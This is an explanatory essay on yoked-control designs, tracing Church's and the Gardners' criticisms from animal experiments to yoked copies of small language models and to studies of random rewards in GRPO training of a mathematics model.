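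A second experiment in the 1967 paper tested whether earlier control over shocks could protect dogs from the effects of inescapable ones. Nine dogs first had ten trials in the box, where they could escape by jumping. The next day they had 64 inescapable shocks of five seconds each in the harness, and on the third day they went back to the box. They escaped about as well as dogs that had spent the second day in the harness without shocks. Nine dogs that had the inescapable shocks without the earlier box trials did significantly worse over 40 trials. The dogs that had escaped before also pressed the panels more during the inescapable shocks, although pressing had no effect.

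To test whether any earlier shocks in the box would have had the same effect, Seligman and Maier gave nine more dogs ten trials there that ended at preset times, matched to the average for the dogs that could escape. These dogs got no protection, which supports the idea that control mattered, whichever explanation of why is right. However, the researchers added this group after finishing the others, so they did not assign its dogs at random along with the rest.

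### The executive monkeys

An earlier experiment shows that nonrandom assignment can badly mislead. In 1958, the psychologist Joseph Brady described pairs of monkeys in restraining chairs. One monkey in each pair, the "executive", had to press a lever to prevent shocks that otherwise came every 20 seconds. The other got the same shocks, but its lever did nothing. Sessions alternated between six hours on and six hours off. The executives developed ulcers and died, and many readers concluded that responsibility harms health.

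Brady made the fastest responders the executives instead of assigning the monkeys at random. Fast responders may have been more anxious and more likely to get ulcers in either role. Suppose that 40% of fast monkeys and 10% of slow ones would get ulcers regardless of role. Brady's method would then produce ulcers in 40% of the executives and 10% of the others, even though the role had no effect. Assigning roles by coin toss would give both groups an expected rate of 25%. Later researchers failed to replicate Brady's finding, and in the dog experiment the animals without control did worse.

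Researchers who train language models could make a similar mistake by choosing the more promising model, or the run with the better start, to receive the contingent rewards. Choosing by coin toss removes this problem but not the next one.

### How leaders can respond more without learning

In 1964 the psychologist Russell Church argued that random differences between subjects can produce a systematic difference between leaders and partners, because the leader's behaviour affects both animals' outcomes and the partner's affects neither. Willner (1978), in *What does the headless cockroach remember?*, explains the argument for animals that avoid shocks. The shocks stop for both animals if the leader makes the right response, but continue for both if only the partner makes it.

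The same asymmetry exists with rewards, and an invented example shows its size. Half of all animals are excited by food and press a lever once after every pellet, while the other half never press. These tendencies are fixed, so no animal learns. Each session starts with a free pellet for both members of a pair. Each press by the leader then earns another pellet for both, up to ten. The experimenter counts the presses that follow earned pellets.

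If the leader is responsive, the free pellet makes it press, and each press earns a pellet that makes it press again, until it has earned ten. If the leader is unresponsive, neither animal receives an earned pellet. Random pairing makes four kinds of pair equally likely.

| Leader | Partner | Pellets earned for each | Leader's presses | Partner's presses |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Responsive | Responsive | 10 | 10 | 10 |
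| Responsive | Unresponsive | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Unresponsive | Responsive | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unresponsive | Unresponsive | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | | **5** | **5** | **2.5** |

Leaders press twice as often as partners, even though random assignment and yoking both worked as intended: half of each group is responsive, and both groups receive five earned pellets on average. The difference arises because responsive leaders always receive these pellets, while responsive partners receive them only when their leader is also responsive.

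More generally, let $s$ be the number of responses that a subject makes per outcome, and let $n(s)$ be the number of outcomes that it would earn as leader. Leaders make $\mathbb{E}[s\,n(s)]$ responses on average. A partner's responsiveness is independent of its leader's, so partners make $\mathbb{E}[s]\,\mathbb{E}[n(s)]$. The difference is

$$\mathbb{E}[s\,n(s)]-\mathbb{E}[s]\,\mathbb{E}[n(s)]=\mathrm{Cov}\bigl(s,n(s)\bigr),$$

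the covariance between responsiveness and outcomes earned, which is positive when the more responsive subjects also earn more. In the example it is 5 − (0.5 × 5) = 2.5. Testing more pairs measures this difference more precisely but doesn't shrink it. The bias would disappear if every subject were equally responsive.

The same reasoning applies to lasting harm from shocks. Suppose half the dogs are especially sensitive to shock and escape quickly, so that as leaders they receive one unit of shock, and each unit does them two units of harm. The less sensitive dogs receive three units as leaders, and each unit does them one unit of harm. The leaders then suffer an average of (2 + 3)/2 = 2.5 units of harm. Yoked dogs of both kinds receive two units of shock on average, so they suffer an average of (4 + 2)/2 = 3 units of harm, even though having control does not itself protect any dog. Giving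 every yoked dog the average shock, as Seligman and Maier did, does not change this result.

The untreated dogs help us judge whether such a bias could explain the actual result. In this example, the shocks harm the leaders only slightly less than their partners. In the experiment, the leaders failed on an average of 2.63 trials, close to the 2.25 for untreated dogs and far below the 7.25 for yoked dogs. The bias alone could produce this result only if the shocks did almost no harm to any dog acting as leader but a great deal to similar dogs acting as partners. That seems unlikely, although groups of eight dogs are too small to rule it out.

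### Shocks that arrive at the right moment

Lasting differences between subjects are only part of the problem with yoking. Willner worked with cockroaches that had no heads and only one leg, hung above a dish of salt water. The trained insect got a shock every second while its leg touched the water, and its partner got a shock at the same moments. In an easy version of the task, the trained insects kept their legs in the water for 7.3 seconds per minute over the first 15 minutes of training, compared with about 42 seconds per minute for their partners.

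Shock makes a headless cockroach lift its leg even without training. The trained insect always gets the shock when its leg is down, so lifting it makes a difference. Its yoked partner gets a shock only when the trained insect's leg is down, so it is often shocked when its own leg is already up and not shocked when its own leg sinks at other times. A fixed reflex could therefore keep the trained insect's leg higher than its partner's, even if the two insects were identical and neither learned. Willner cites Church and a colleague, who had raised this objection to yoking for this preparation in particular.

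A later test does not necessarily avoid the problem, because leg position can also affect its result. Willner retrained some insects after a delay, this time making the shocks depend on each insect's own leg position. Former leaders needed fewer shocks than before if they were retested within half an hour, but their legs had not yet sunk back to the original position, which made the task easier. Differences in leg position accounted for the apparent memory. When Willner trained insects to lower the leg instead, retraining 15 minutes later showed no advantage.

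The former partners had also changed, and for up to an hour they took more shocks than untrained insects had. Comparing the leaders only with these partners would have exaggerated how much the leaders had retained, so an untreated group was as useful with cockroaches as with dogs.

### Whether the error is unavoidable

Gardner and Gardner (1988) took the criticism much further in *Feedforward versus feedbackward*. They argued that every possible experiment designed to isolate the effect of consequences contains an *ex post facto* (after-the-fact) error that invalidates it. They also thought that contingency models of learning had a basic logical defect, and that animals' responses to stimuli explained the results more simply.

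In an ordinary experiment, the experimenter assigns each subject a treatment before the subject does anything. Under a contingency, the experimenter can assign only a rule. How many outcomes the leader gets, and when, depends on what it does, so its treatment is partly a result of the behaviour the experimenter wants to explain. The partner's behaviour doesn't affect its own treatment. The Gardners' later book, *The Structure of Learning*, discusses yoked controls under the headings of subject selection and readiness. Subject selection corresponds roughly to the responsive animals in the pellet example, and readiness to the moment at which each cockroach gets its shock.

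The 1988 article drew many published replies, including ones by Skinner, Staddon and Timberlake. Wasserman (1988) discussed the yoked design in *Response bias in the yoked control procedure*, and Charles Catania and Eliot Shimoff replied with "Why contingencies won't go away". After reviewing reactions to the argument, Church still concluded that the yoked control's flaws were serious and that modifying the design could not correct them.

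Suppose the experimenter in the pellet example adds a common test after the yoked sessions. Every animal gets ten free pellets, and presses no longer earn anything. Leaders and partners now both press five times on average, because half of each group is responsive and every animal gets the same pellets. The difference seen during training disappears, as it should, since no animal learned. A test that gives every subject the same outcomes, or no outcomes at all, therefore removes the part of the bias that comes from immediate reactions.

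It doesn't remove all of the bias. Suppose that receiving ten pellets makes any responsive animal permanently more excitable, so that it presses 12 times instead of 10 in the test, whether or not it controlled the pellets. All the responsive leaders received ten pellets, but only half of the responsive partners did. Leaders therefore average 6 presses in the test and partners average 5.5. This difference comes from the animals' different exposure to pellets, not from learning the contingency.

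The Gardners were right that a contingency lets subjects partly select their own treatment, but the claim that this ruins every experiment seems too strong. The amount of bias depends on how much subjects differ, what the outcome does to them directly, and when the experimenter measures them. Comparing measurements from the same animal avoids some of this bias. In Schwartz and Williams's experiment with two keys, the same pigeons provided both measurements, so a permanent difference between responsive and unresponsive birds cannot explain why the pigeons pecked less at the key that cancelled their food. But a bird's momentary readiness to peck could still differ between keys.

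### What yoking equates and what it leaves free

Strict yoking equates the number, size and timing of outcomes within each pair. Averaged yoking, as in the dog experiment, equates only the group averages. Neither method equates what the learners do. A leader that discovers a rewarded action will usually repeat it, so it practices that action more and sees more of its other effects. The perception experiment comparing kittens that walked with kittens that were carried has the same problem. With language models, a leader and partner can receive identical rewards while writing different answers, so any training acts on different text.

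The leader's and partner's outputs can also differ in how much effort or prompt space they take. Brady's executives had to press a lever throughout their shifts, while their partners could stop pressing without penalty. Even with random assignment, a difference in their health could have come from the work rather than from having control. Similarly, if longer answers earn more reward, the leader may write more and fill its prompt faster than the partner. Researchers can measure or limit such differences, for example by fixing the length of answers, but matching the rewards does not remove them.

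Yoking also does not match an outcome to the learner's state when the outcome arrives. A pellet earned by a hungry, active leader may reach a partner that is asleep, and a shock delivered while one cockroach's leg is down may reach another whose leg is up. Using identical copies of a language model would remove lasting differences between subjects, like those behind the pellet example, but the copies can still be in different states once their outputs differ.

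## Yoked copies of one language model

Two copies of a language model start with the same weights, so they lack the individual differences behind Church's objection to yoking. Schulz trained such copies in yoked pairs and then had each learn a new task.

The experiment measured how fast the copies learned the new task, not how much they improved at the task that earned the rewards. Schulz calls this speed *plasticity*. A model's current scores may be a poor guide to its plasticity. *Training Language Models That Can Continue to Learn* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) found that pulling the weights more strongly towards zero during a model's original training made the model better at learning later. It also found that the model with the lowest prediction error at the end of that training was not necessarily the best after further training.

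Copies also provide an unusually good baseline. Schulz and Scheuber (2026) point out in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* that an untrained copy preserves a model's earlier state, whereas doctors cannot go back and examine a patient as they were before an illness. A reliable difference between the trained model and the untrained copy must come from the training, but it doesn't show which part of the training was responsible. Testing the contingency requires a comparison copy that goes through the same training with only the contingency removed.

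### The button game

The main experiments used Qwen3-0.6B, a language model with about 0.6 billion parameters. Schulz trained only 37.7 million of them, all in the last four of the model's 28 layers. In the game, the model gets a text prompt with the name of a room and chooses A or B, then chooses again. Each play of the game, called an episode, ends in one of four answers: AA, AB, BA or BB. Rewards come only after both choices.

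Before the experiment, the model learned to answer BA in one room and AB in another through 128 supervised updates, in which the training examples supplied the correct answers. Both copies in a pair start from the resulting weights, called the *starting checkpoint*. Starting with a rule the model already follows resembles post-training, in which developers adjust behaviour a model has already acquired. It also leaves little room for improvement in the game itself, which is another reason to look at later learning.

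The next stage, exposure, lasted 64 updates. In each update, a copy played the game eight times in the BA room, and its weights were changed once, using two gradients that counted equally. One came from the rewards. The other, the *rehearsal update*, trained the copy to keep answering AB in the other room and was the same for every copy, whatever its rewards.

In Experiment 1, each copy sampled its own answers. The *contingent copy* received a reward with probability .9 after BA and .1 after any other answer (ΔP = .8). Its *yoked copy* received the same rewards in the same order, whatever it answered. Both copies also received a penalty of 0.2 whenever they chose B first, which stood for the effort of pressing the panel in the dog experiment. Without this penalty, the yoked copy's answers would have had no consequences. The reward gradient followed REINFORCE, and each episode's baseline was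 the average reward minus penalty of the other seven episodes.

The contingent and yoked copies soon behaved very differently. Across the first eight pairs, the contingent copies answered BA in 4,039 of 4,096 episodes, while the yoked copies did so in 634. The yoked copies most often answered AA, which avoids the cost. They gave that answer 2,369 times, compared with 23 times for the contingent copies.

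### Carrying only the weights into the test

Exposure could affect the later test in ways unrelated to what the copies learned. A copy could read about its earlier episodes if the prompt still contained a record of them, so Schulz cleared the prompt. Adam, the optimizer that turns gradients into weight changes, keeps running averages of past gradients. These averages would influence the first updates of the test, so every copy started the test with a fresh optimizer.

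The scale of the weights can also affect how fast a model learns. Suppose a simplified unit in a network has an incoming weight $u$ and an outgoing weight $v$, and contributes $uv$ to the output. Its contribution is 4 if both weights are 2, and also if $u$ is 4 and $v$ is 1. A small step of plain gradient descent changes that contribution in proportion to $u^2+v^2$, which is 8 in the first case and 17 in the second. The two networks start with the same output, but the second learns about twice as fast. To remove such differences, Schulz rescaled the incoming weights of every hidden unit to a standard size and adjusted its outgoing weights to compensate, which left each copy's answers unchanged.

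The test used a new room and new symbols, X and Y, in place of A and B. Each copy trained separately on four targets, the equivalents of BA, AB, AA and BB, and repeated each run with the symbols swapped. The target earned a reward with probability .9 and other answers with probability .1, with the same cost as before. Each of the 32 updates raised the expected reward minus cost, calculated directly from the copy's probabilities rather than from sampled answers, so lucky answers didn't affect the measured speed.

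Schulz measured performance before the first update and after 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 updates. A copy's *gain* is the average of the six later measurements minus the first. The *effect* is the contingent copy's gain minus its twin's, averaged over the four targets. The figures for Experiment 1 are in points, each a hundredth of a unit of expected reward after the cost.

### Contingent copies learned faster

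| Comparison in Experiment 1 | Difference in gain (points) | 95% interval | Positive in |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Contingent minus yoked, original starting checkpoint | 4.02 | 2.76 to 5.16 | 8 of 8 pairs |
| Contingent minus yoked, eight new starting checkpoints | 3.02 | 2.47 to 3.57 | 8 of 8 checkpoints |
| Contingent minus yoked, larger model | 3.90 | 2.29 to 5.51 | 4 of 4 checkpoints |
| Contingent minus reference | 3.81 | 3.29 to 4.34 | 8 of 8 checkpoints |
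| Yoked minus reference | 0.56 | −0.22 to 1.50 | 6 of 8 checkpoints |

The contingent copies learned the new task faster in all of the first eight pairs, but by update 16 both kinds of copy had reached the same performance, close to the maximum.

A head start cannot explain the whole difference. For the repeated-answer targets, AA and BB, the contingent copies began 2.36 and 0.88 points of probability behind, but after four updates they were 9.66 and 12.21 points ahead. Neither AA nor BB was ever the rewarded answer, which also reduces the concern that the copies were only relearning an answer they had practised. The effect was largest, at 5.39 points, for BA, where practice could have helped directly.

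All eight pairs came from one starting checkpoint, so the effect might have been peculiar to it. Schulz trained eight more starting checkpoints and ran three pairs from each. The effect was a little smaller but positive for every checkpoint. It was also positive for all four starting checkpoints of Qwen3-1.7B, a model about three times as large.

The replication was weaker for AB, the reverse of the rewarded answer, BA. In principle, AB is the most informative target, because a preference for BA should make it harder to learn. The effect was at least 3.27 points for every target in the original pairs, but only 0.61 points for AB in the new checkpoints, with an interval from −0.52 to 1.82. All the copies had kept practising AB in the rehearsal updates and already gave that answer often at the start of the test, so they had less left to learn, which may explain the small effect. Still, this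 result provides little evidence that contingent rewards speed up the learning of an opposite rule.

The *reference copies* take the place of the untreated dogs. They received the rehearsal updates during exposure but learned nothing from rewards. The yoked copies learned about as fast as the reference copies, and the lower end of the interval is a deficit of only 0.22 points. The contingent copies learned faster than both. In the dog experiment, by contrast, the yoked dogs did worse than the untreated dogs, and the dogs with control did no better.

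The cost complicates this comparison because the yoked copies' answers did determine their costs, and the copies learned to avoid them. Learning this may have helped them later and hidden some harm from the noncontingent rewards. It may also be that neither this learning nor the rewards had much effect. Either way, control over a small cost did not give the yoked copies a clear advantage over the reference copies, so the mere existence of a contingency does not seem to speed later learning.

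The contingent copies had also practised BA thousands of times. To measure the effect of practice, Schulz trained a fourth arm of *matched clones*. Each clone received supervised updates on the answers that a contingent copy had given, in the same order, but without the rewards for individual episodes. The clones gained 3.35 points more than the reference copies, compared with 3.81 for the contingent copies. Training on the practised answers was therefore enough to produce about 88% of the benefit.

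The contingency is still relevant, because the rewards were the reason the contingent copies gave those answers so often. Giving those answers may have served as practice, which then sped up learning. But the clones got most of the benefit from the practice material alone, without any reward in their own training.

### Whether Church's bias returns

The copies diverge after their first few random answers. Schulz argues that random draws, unlike individual differences, don't systematically favour either copy. That is true of the draws, but their later effects differ between the copies because only the contingent copy's answers influence the rewards. If chance leaves some copies easier to change than others, and those copies earn more rewards when they are the contingent copy, the same bias occurs as in the pellet example.

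This bias could matter in Experiment 1 only if the contingent copies differed substantially in how many rewards they earned. They almost always answered BA, so each would have earned about 455 rewards in its 512 episodes, with a typical chance variation of about 7. A variation of 1 or 2% cannot produce much bias, even if the copies differed greatly in responsiveness. Differences in reward totals are therefore unlikely to explain the effect.

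The timing of the rewards is harder to dismiss. Unlike the shocks in Willner's cockroach experiment, a reward in the button game triggers no reflex. The reward is never part of the copy's input, and it only determines how an update changes the copy's tendency to give the preceding answer. But this means the same rewards can produce very different updates.

Suppose the contingent copy answers BA in all eight episodes of an update and receives seven rewards. Each rewarded episode has an advantage of 1 − 6/7 = 1/7, and the unrewarded one has an advantage of 0 − 1 = −1. The eight advantages add up to zero and all apply to the same answer, so the reward part of the update is exactly zero. The cost has no effect because it is the same in every episode. Now suppose the yoked copy receives the same seven rewards after a mixture of answers, and the one unrewarded answer happens to be AA. The rewards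 then make AA less probable and the copy's other answers more probable, purely by chance.

This was common. The contingent copies gave an answer other than BA only 57 times, so at most 57 of their 512 updates contained more than one answer. In at least 455 updates, or 89%, the reward gradient defined by this rule was zero, although Adam could still carry over some influence from earlier gradients. The yoked copies received the same rewards but gave more varied answers, so chance rewards could keep pushing their weights in different directions.

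Surprisingly, these few informative updates were enough to make the contingent copies learn faster than the reference copies. These updates may have stopped the rehearsal updates, which favour AB, from changing the answers in the BA room. Whenever a copy began to answer AB there, it would usually lose a reward, and the next update would discourage that answer. The clones' supervised updates would also have protected BA. This is speculation, but researchers could test it by checking whether the reference copies' answers in the BA room drifted during exposure.

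### Answers written in advance

Experiment 2 removed the contingent copy's influence over its own training. Schulz wrote both copies' answers and rewards before training began, and the copies trained on those answers instead of producing their own. Both copies in a pair had the same answers in the same order. In every update, exactly two of the eight answers were BA and exactly two episodes had a reward.

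The contingent copy was always rewarded after the two BA answers, while the *noncontingent copy* was rewarded in two episodes chosen without regard to the answers. There was no penalty, because penalizing a particular answer would have created a contingency for both copies. After the same 64 updates, only the weights were kept, as before.

The new task was less like the original game. It had three answer options instead of two and required three answers in a row, with a different prompt format and new symbols. Training was supervised, and performance was measured as the probability that the model gave the whole correct sequence. Schulz measured the gain over only the first eight updates, and chose that window before generating the exposure data.

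The contingent copies gained 8.67 points more than the noncontingent copies, with an interval from 7.71 to 9.45. The difference was positive in all 16 pairs. (These are points of probability over a shorter window, so the effect is not comparable in size with the 4.02 points in Experiment 1.)

Church's bias cannot affect this comparison, because neither copy can influence the number, timing or order of its outcomes. The fixed schedule also avoids the after-the-fact error described in *Feedforward versus feedbackward*, because the experimenter assigned the entire treatment in advance. The experiment is in a sense consistent with Church's view that no modification could repair the yoked design, since it no longer uses yoking.

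It also doesn't use the model's own outputs, so if a copy would have preferred to answer AB, that preference had no effect on which answer the update used or whether a reward followed. Schulz says the contingent copy has control in the sense used in animal learning, which requires rewards to depend on the executed answers but does not require the subject to choose them. This is a reasonable definition of the manipulation, but the result concerns the match between answers and rewards in the training data. Only Experiment 1 lets a model influence what happens to it, and in that experiment the copies' practice differs.

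The schedule gives the contingent copy one advantage that more pairs would not remove. Both copies start by favouring BA, and the contingent copy is rewarded only for following that rule, while most of the other copy's rewards go to different answers. The contingent copy might learn faster because its rewards follow a rule, or because training preserves a rule it already knows. Another arm that consistently rewarded AA or BB would help to distinguish these possibilities. Schulz suggests later work on rewarding rules that the model doesn't already follow.

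Experiment 2 also compared only two arms, so it cannot show whether consistent rewards helped or random rewards did harm. The reference copies in Experiment 1 don't settle this, because the yoked copies there trained on their own answers and could avoid harm. All 16 pairs in Experiment 2 came from the original starting checkpoint, so the replication with new checkpoints applies only to Experiment 1.

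Another problem is that the contingent copies began 2.92 points ahead on the new task. The gain subtracts this lead but doesn't remove all of its effects, because a probability near zero rises slowly at first and then faster. As an invented example, suppose one copy starts at 7% and another at 4%, and training raises the log-odds of the correct answer by two units in both. Their probabilities rise to 35.7% and 23.5%, so the first copy gains 9.2 points more despite the equal change in log-odds. A small head start could therefore account for an effect as large as the one in Experiment 2. Schulz acknowledges that a higher start can change how fast the probability rises, and that only Experiment 1 has an analysis that separates the two.

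### Where the advantage lies

That analysis replaces each copy with a linear stand-in, a simplified model of how the copy responds to training. Let $f$ be the scores from which a copy calculates its answer probabilities. The Jacobian, $J$, records how much each score changes when each weight changes slightly. If $L$ is the training loss and $\eta$ is the step size, one small step of plain gradient descent changes the scores by about

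$$\Delta f \approx -\eta\,JJ^{\mathsf T}\,\nabla_f L.$$

The Jacobian appears twice because it determines both how an error in the scores changes the weights and how those weight changes affect the scores. The starting answers, $f$, affect learning through the copy's initial errors. The test used Adam, which also rescales the steps, but a simulation still needs the Jacobian and the starting answers. Since the two are separate, a researcher can swap one between copies without changing the other.

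Schulz simulated the test from each copy's own answers and Jacobian, without training the copies, and saved the forecasts before running it. The average error over the first eight updates was 0.51 points. For the four targets, the predicted effects were between 3.08 and 5.39 points, and the observed effects were between 3.27 and 5.39.

The simulation then gave both copies the Jacobian of the starting checkpoint while keeping their different starting answers. The predicted effects nearly disappeared, ranging from −1.44 to 0.38 points. Swapping the two copies' Jacobians reversed the predicted advantage. The contingent copies in the stand-in therefore learned faster because each training step moved their answers more effectively, with almost no contribution from their starting answers.

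This is good evidence that a head start doesn't explain Experiment 1. It also supports the claim that exposure changed the weights in a way that an ordinary test of answers could miss. But the Jacobian describes only the result of exposure, not how exposure produced it, since contingent rewards, supervised practice and preservation of an old rule could all change the Jacobian.

### Dependence or a steady push

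Schulz leaves open whether faster learning requires rewards that depend on the answers, or only training that consistently pushes the answers in one direction. Experiment 2 doesn't separate these explanations, because training pushed the two copies very differently.

With two rewards among eight episodes, a rewarded answer has an advantage of 1 − 1/7 = 6/7 and an unrewarded answer has an advantage of 0 − 2/7 = −2/7. In every update, the two BA answers in the contingent copy's data therefore have a combined advantage of 12/7. Over 64 updates, this adds up to about 110. For the noncontingent copy, each BA answer has a one-in-four chance of a reward, so its average advantage is

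$$\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac67-\tfrac34\cdot\tfrac27=0.$$

Some of one copy's updates favour BA and others discourage it, and over the whole of training they nearly cancel. The other copy receives the same number of rewards, but its updates accumulate.

Within a single update of this kind, making rewards depend on an answer is the same as pushing the model towards that answer. The average step is proportional to ΔP, so a researcher cannot get one without the other by rearranging the rewards. But a programmer could produce the same push without calling anything a reward, by giving the BA answers a fixed weight of 6/7 and the others −2/7. The calculation and the resulting model weights would be identical to those from the contingent copy's training.

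The matched clones in Experiment 1 are the closest existing test. They received fairly consistent supervised updates, without rewards, and gained nearly as much as the contingent copies. This favours the simpler explanation that consistent training matters and that contingent rewards are one way to provide it. The result isn't conclusive, because supervised updates differ from reward-weighted ones in size as well as source. A clone in Experiment 2 with updates of a similar size would be more informative.

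Another arm could keep rewards completely dependent on the answer but switch which answer earns them, for example by rewarding BA for a few updates, then AB, then BA again. The effects of these updates would partly cancel over training. If these copies still learned the new task faster than copies with random rewards, the dependence would have an effect beyond that of training consistently in one direction. If the advantage disappeared, consistent direction would be the better explanation.

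### From button games to ordinary training

Schulz and Scheuber class the result as untested in their audit of 43 studies of psychological states in machines. They are concerned that a model trained on human writing could reproduce a familiar description of a state without having a similar process. For a change in the weights, they recommend a *told copy*, an untrained copy that reads the training history in its prompt. If the told copy shows the same change, training produced nothing that a description couldn't. The yoked experiments had no told copy. Before adding one, researchers would have to check that a model this small can use such a description at all.

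The audit's list of alternative explanations also includes ordinary effects of the training procedure, such as rewards that make later updates easier. An effect of this kind appeared in the linear stand-in. This is a serious problem for a psychologist who wants to know whether a model has learned that its actions matter, but less of one for a developer who only wants to know whether reward design affects later training.

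Schulz suggests that noisy graders, whose rewards are partly unrelated to the answer, may slow a model's later learning as well as its current training. Both experiments used small models and short button games, and compared only contingencies at or near the extremes, so they don't show how a partly random reward would affect a large model working on varied tasks. All the evidence also comes from a single author. A direct test would repeat a real post-training run, randomly reassigning the rewards for a larger share of the prompts each time, and then measure how fast each resulting model learns something new.

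## Training gains from rewards that ignore the output

Random rewards can raise a language model's test scores. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model, with rewards given at random regardless of its answers. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a standard test of 500 problems, rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when correct answers were rewarded. Schulz's experiments measured how noncontingent rewards affect later learning, whereas this result concerns the test score itself, which is what developers usually report.

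### Group-relative updates

Researchers call this kind of training reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A program checks each response, usually by comparing its final answer with a known solution, and gives a reward of 1 or 0. A popular update rule for RLVR is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. As Chen, Li and colleagues explain in *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), the model writes a group of $G$ responses to one prompt, and response $i$ with reward $r_i$ has the advantage

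$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

If 4 of 16 responses are correct, each correct one has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Every token (piece of text) in a response is given that response's advantage.

GRPO usually makes several updates from one batch of responses. Let $\rho$ be a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the batch. Each token then contributes

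$$\min\bigl(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\bigr)$$

to the quantity that training maximises, where clip limits $\rho$ to the range between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. With the common setting $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a response with a positive advantage stops pushing a token up once the token is more than 20% more probable than before. A response with a negative advantage stops pushing it down once it is more than 20% less probable.

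### The average update under random rewards

As with REINFORCE, coin-toss rewards have no average effect on a GRPO update without clipping. The advantages in a group always add up to zero and the tosses don't favour any response, so for parameters fixed before the tosses,

$$\mathbb{E}[A\,\nabla_\theta\rho]=\mathbb{E}[A]\;\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta\rho]=0.$$

A model that already solves most problems will mostly be rewarded for correct responses, but this doesn't explain the gain, because most of the penalised responses will also be correct.

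This result doesn't hold with clipping. If earlier updates have made a token more than 20% more probable, clipping removes the upward push when the response is rewarded but leaves the downward push when it isn't, so the average push is downward. For a token that has become more than 20% less probable, the average push is upward. Clipping therefore tends to pull probabilities back towards their old values.

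Clipping can push a common token's probability up but not down. Shao and colleagues give the example of a token with a probability of .85, whose upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach. A token with a probability of .02 reaches its upper limit at .024. On this account, a rare token that becomes more probable by chance tends to lose that gain while a common one keeps it, so the model concentrates on what it already tends to write.

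Clipping has no effect on the first update from a batch, when every ratio is exactly 1. But Shao and colleagues made eight updates per batch, so clipping could affect the later ones. Some training systems also use the same responses more than once. By the second pass, the parameters depend on the random rewards, so the rewards and gradients are no longer independent and the average update can differ from zero even without clipping.

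Finally, the change in the parameters is zero only when averaged over all possible tosses, and a single run gets only one sequence of them. Even the average change in accuracy may not be zero, because a model with low accuracy can gain more from random changes than it can lose. Suppose a model solves a problem 11.9% of the time, which is a log-odds of −2, and a random change is equally likely to move the log-odds up or down by 1. Its success rate becomes 26.9% or 4.7%, for an average of 15.8%.

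### Five kinds of reward

Shao and colleagues compared five rewards, using the same training problems and settings for each.

| Reward | What earns it | Depends on the response? | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Ground truth | The correct answer | Yes | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | The untrained model's most common answer in 64 attempts | Yes | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | A wrong answer that the untrained model often gives | Yes | 24.1 |
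| Random | Nothing; each response has a 50% chance | No | 21.4 |
| Format | Any answer inside the box that the prompt asks for | Yes | 13.8 |

Researchers often call the last three "spurious" rewards, but only the random reward is noncontingent. To earn the incorrect reward, the model has to work through the problem and reach a particular answer, which may be close to the right one. It could therefore learn something useful from the consequences of its responses even though the rewards favoured wrong answers.

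The probability of a random reward made surprisingly little difference as long as it was nonzero. Probabilities of .7, .5, .3 and .001 all eventually led to gains of 15 to 20 points, while a probability of zero led to none. At .001, only about one prompt in each batch of 64 would have had any rewarded response, so nearly all the prompts contributed nothing to the update.

The large gains from random rewards were in the Qwen models built for mathematics. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved clearly only with the four rewards that depend on the response. Models from two other families, Llama and OLMo, mostly stayed the same or got worse with the spurious rewards.

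### A habit the model already had

Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its MATH-500 responses, although it could not run the code and made up the output. It solved 60.9% of the problems for which it wrote code and 28.0% of the others. After training on random rewards, it wrote code in as many as 95.6% of its responses. Shao and colleagues think that training improved the model largely by making it write code more often.

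Using code more often cannot explain the whole gain. If the model had used code on every problem, with the same success rate as before training, it would have scored 60.9%. After training with random rewards, it scored 70.8%. Less repetition may also have helped. Qwen's mathematics models tended to repeat themselves, and rewarding them for not doing so also raised their scores.

Much of the improvement was possible without any training. When the researchers made the model begin each response with "Let's solve this using Python", its accuracy rose from 49.4% to 64.4%. Placeholder Latin text in the prompt raised it to 68.8%, only two points below the model trained on random rewards. Other meaningless text didn't always help, but the starting score of 49.4% understated what the model could do, which made the gain from training on any reward look larger than it would have with a better prompt.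 Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raise this problem for several reinforcement-learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, by comparing their starting scores with official or standardised evaluations.

### Whether clipping is responsible

Shao and colleagues tested the clipping explanation by turning clipping off in the code, enlarging the groups of responses used for each update, or collecting fewer responses at a time. The last two methods left only one update per batch, so the ratio that clipping limits stayed at 1. With clipping, random rewards improved accuracy consistently across runs. Without it, accuracy did not meaningfully improve on average, although some runs with clipping turned off in the code did reach high scores. The last two methods also made one-eighth as many updates, so their results don't separate the effect of clipping from the effect of more training.

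Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with similar settings and got nearly the opposite result. Accuracy often improved without clipping and could decline with it. Clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens, and they estimated that the unclipped part of the training signal was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. They concluded that the model could not be learning anything useful from clipping.

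This estimate is weaker evidence than it seems, because it compares sizes rather than averages. Under random rewards, the unclipped part is large but pushes in a different direction each time, so its total over $n$ updates grows roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$, while a consistent bias grows in proportion to $n$. If the ratio were exactly 17 and every correction pushed the same way, the bias would match the unclipped part after 17² = 289 updates. The runs that improved without clipping are more convincing, because they show that clipping isn't necessary for a gain, though it may still have contributed in the original experiment.

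Another possibility is that random rewards help by making the model more confident. Researchers measure this with entropy, which is lower when the model concentrates its probability on fewer responses. Chen and colleagues found that entropy fell with clipping and rose without it, but accuracy could improve in either case. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on harder problems with clipping, its accuracy fluctuated without improving much. Lower entropy therefore seems neither necessary nor sufficient for accuracy to improve.

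Chen and colleagues instead emphasise how well the model already performs. Suppose $n$ of $G$ responses are correct. Before division by the standard deviation, accurate rewards would give the correct responses a combined advantage of

$$\frac{n(G-n)}{G}.$$

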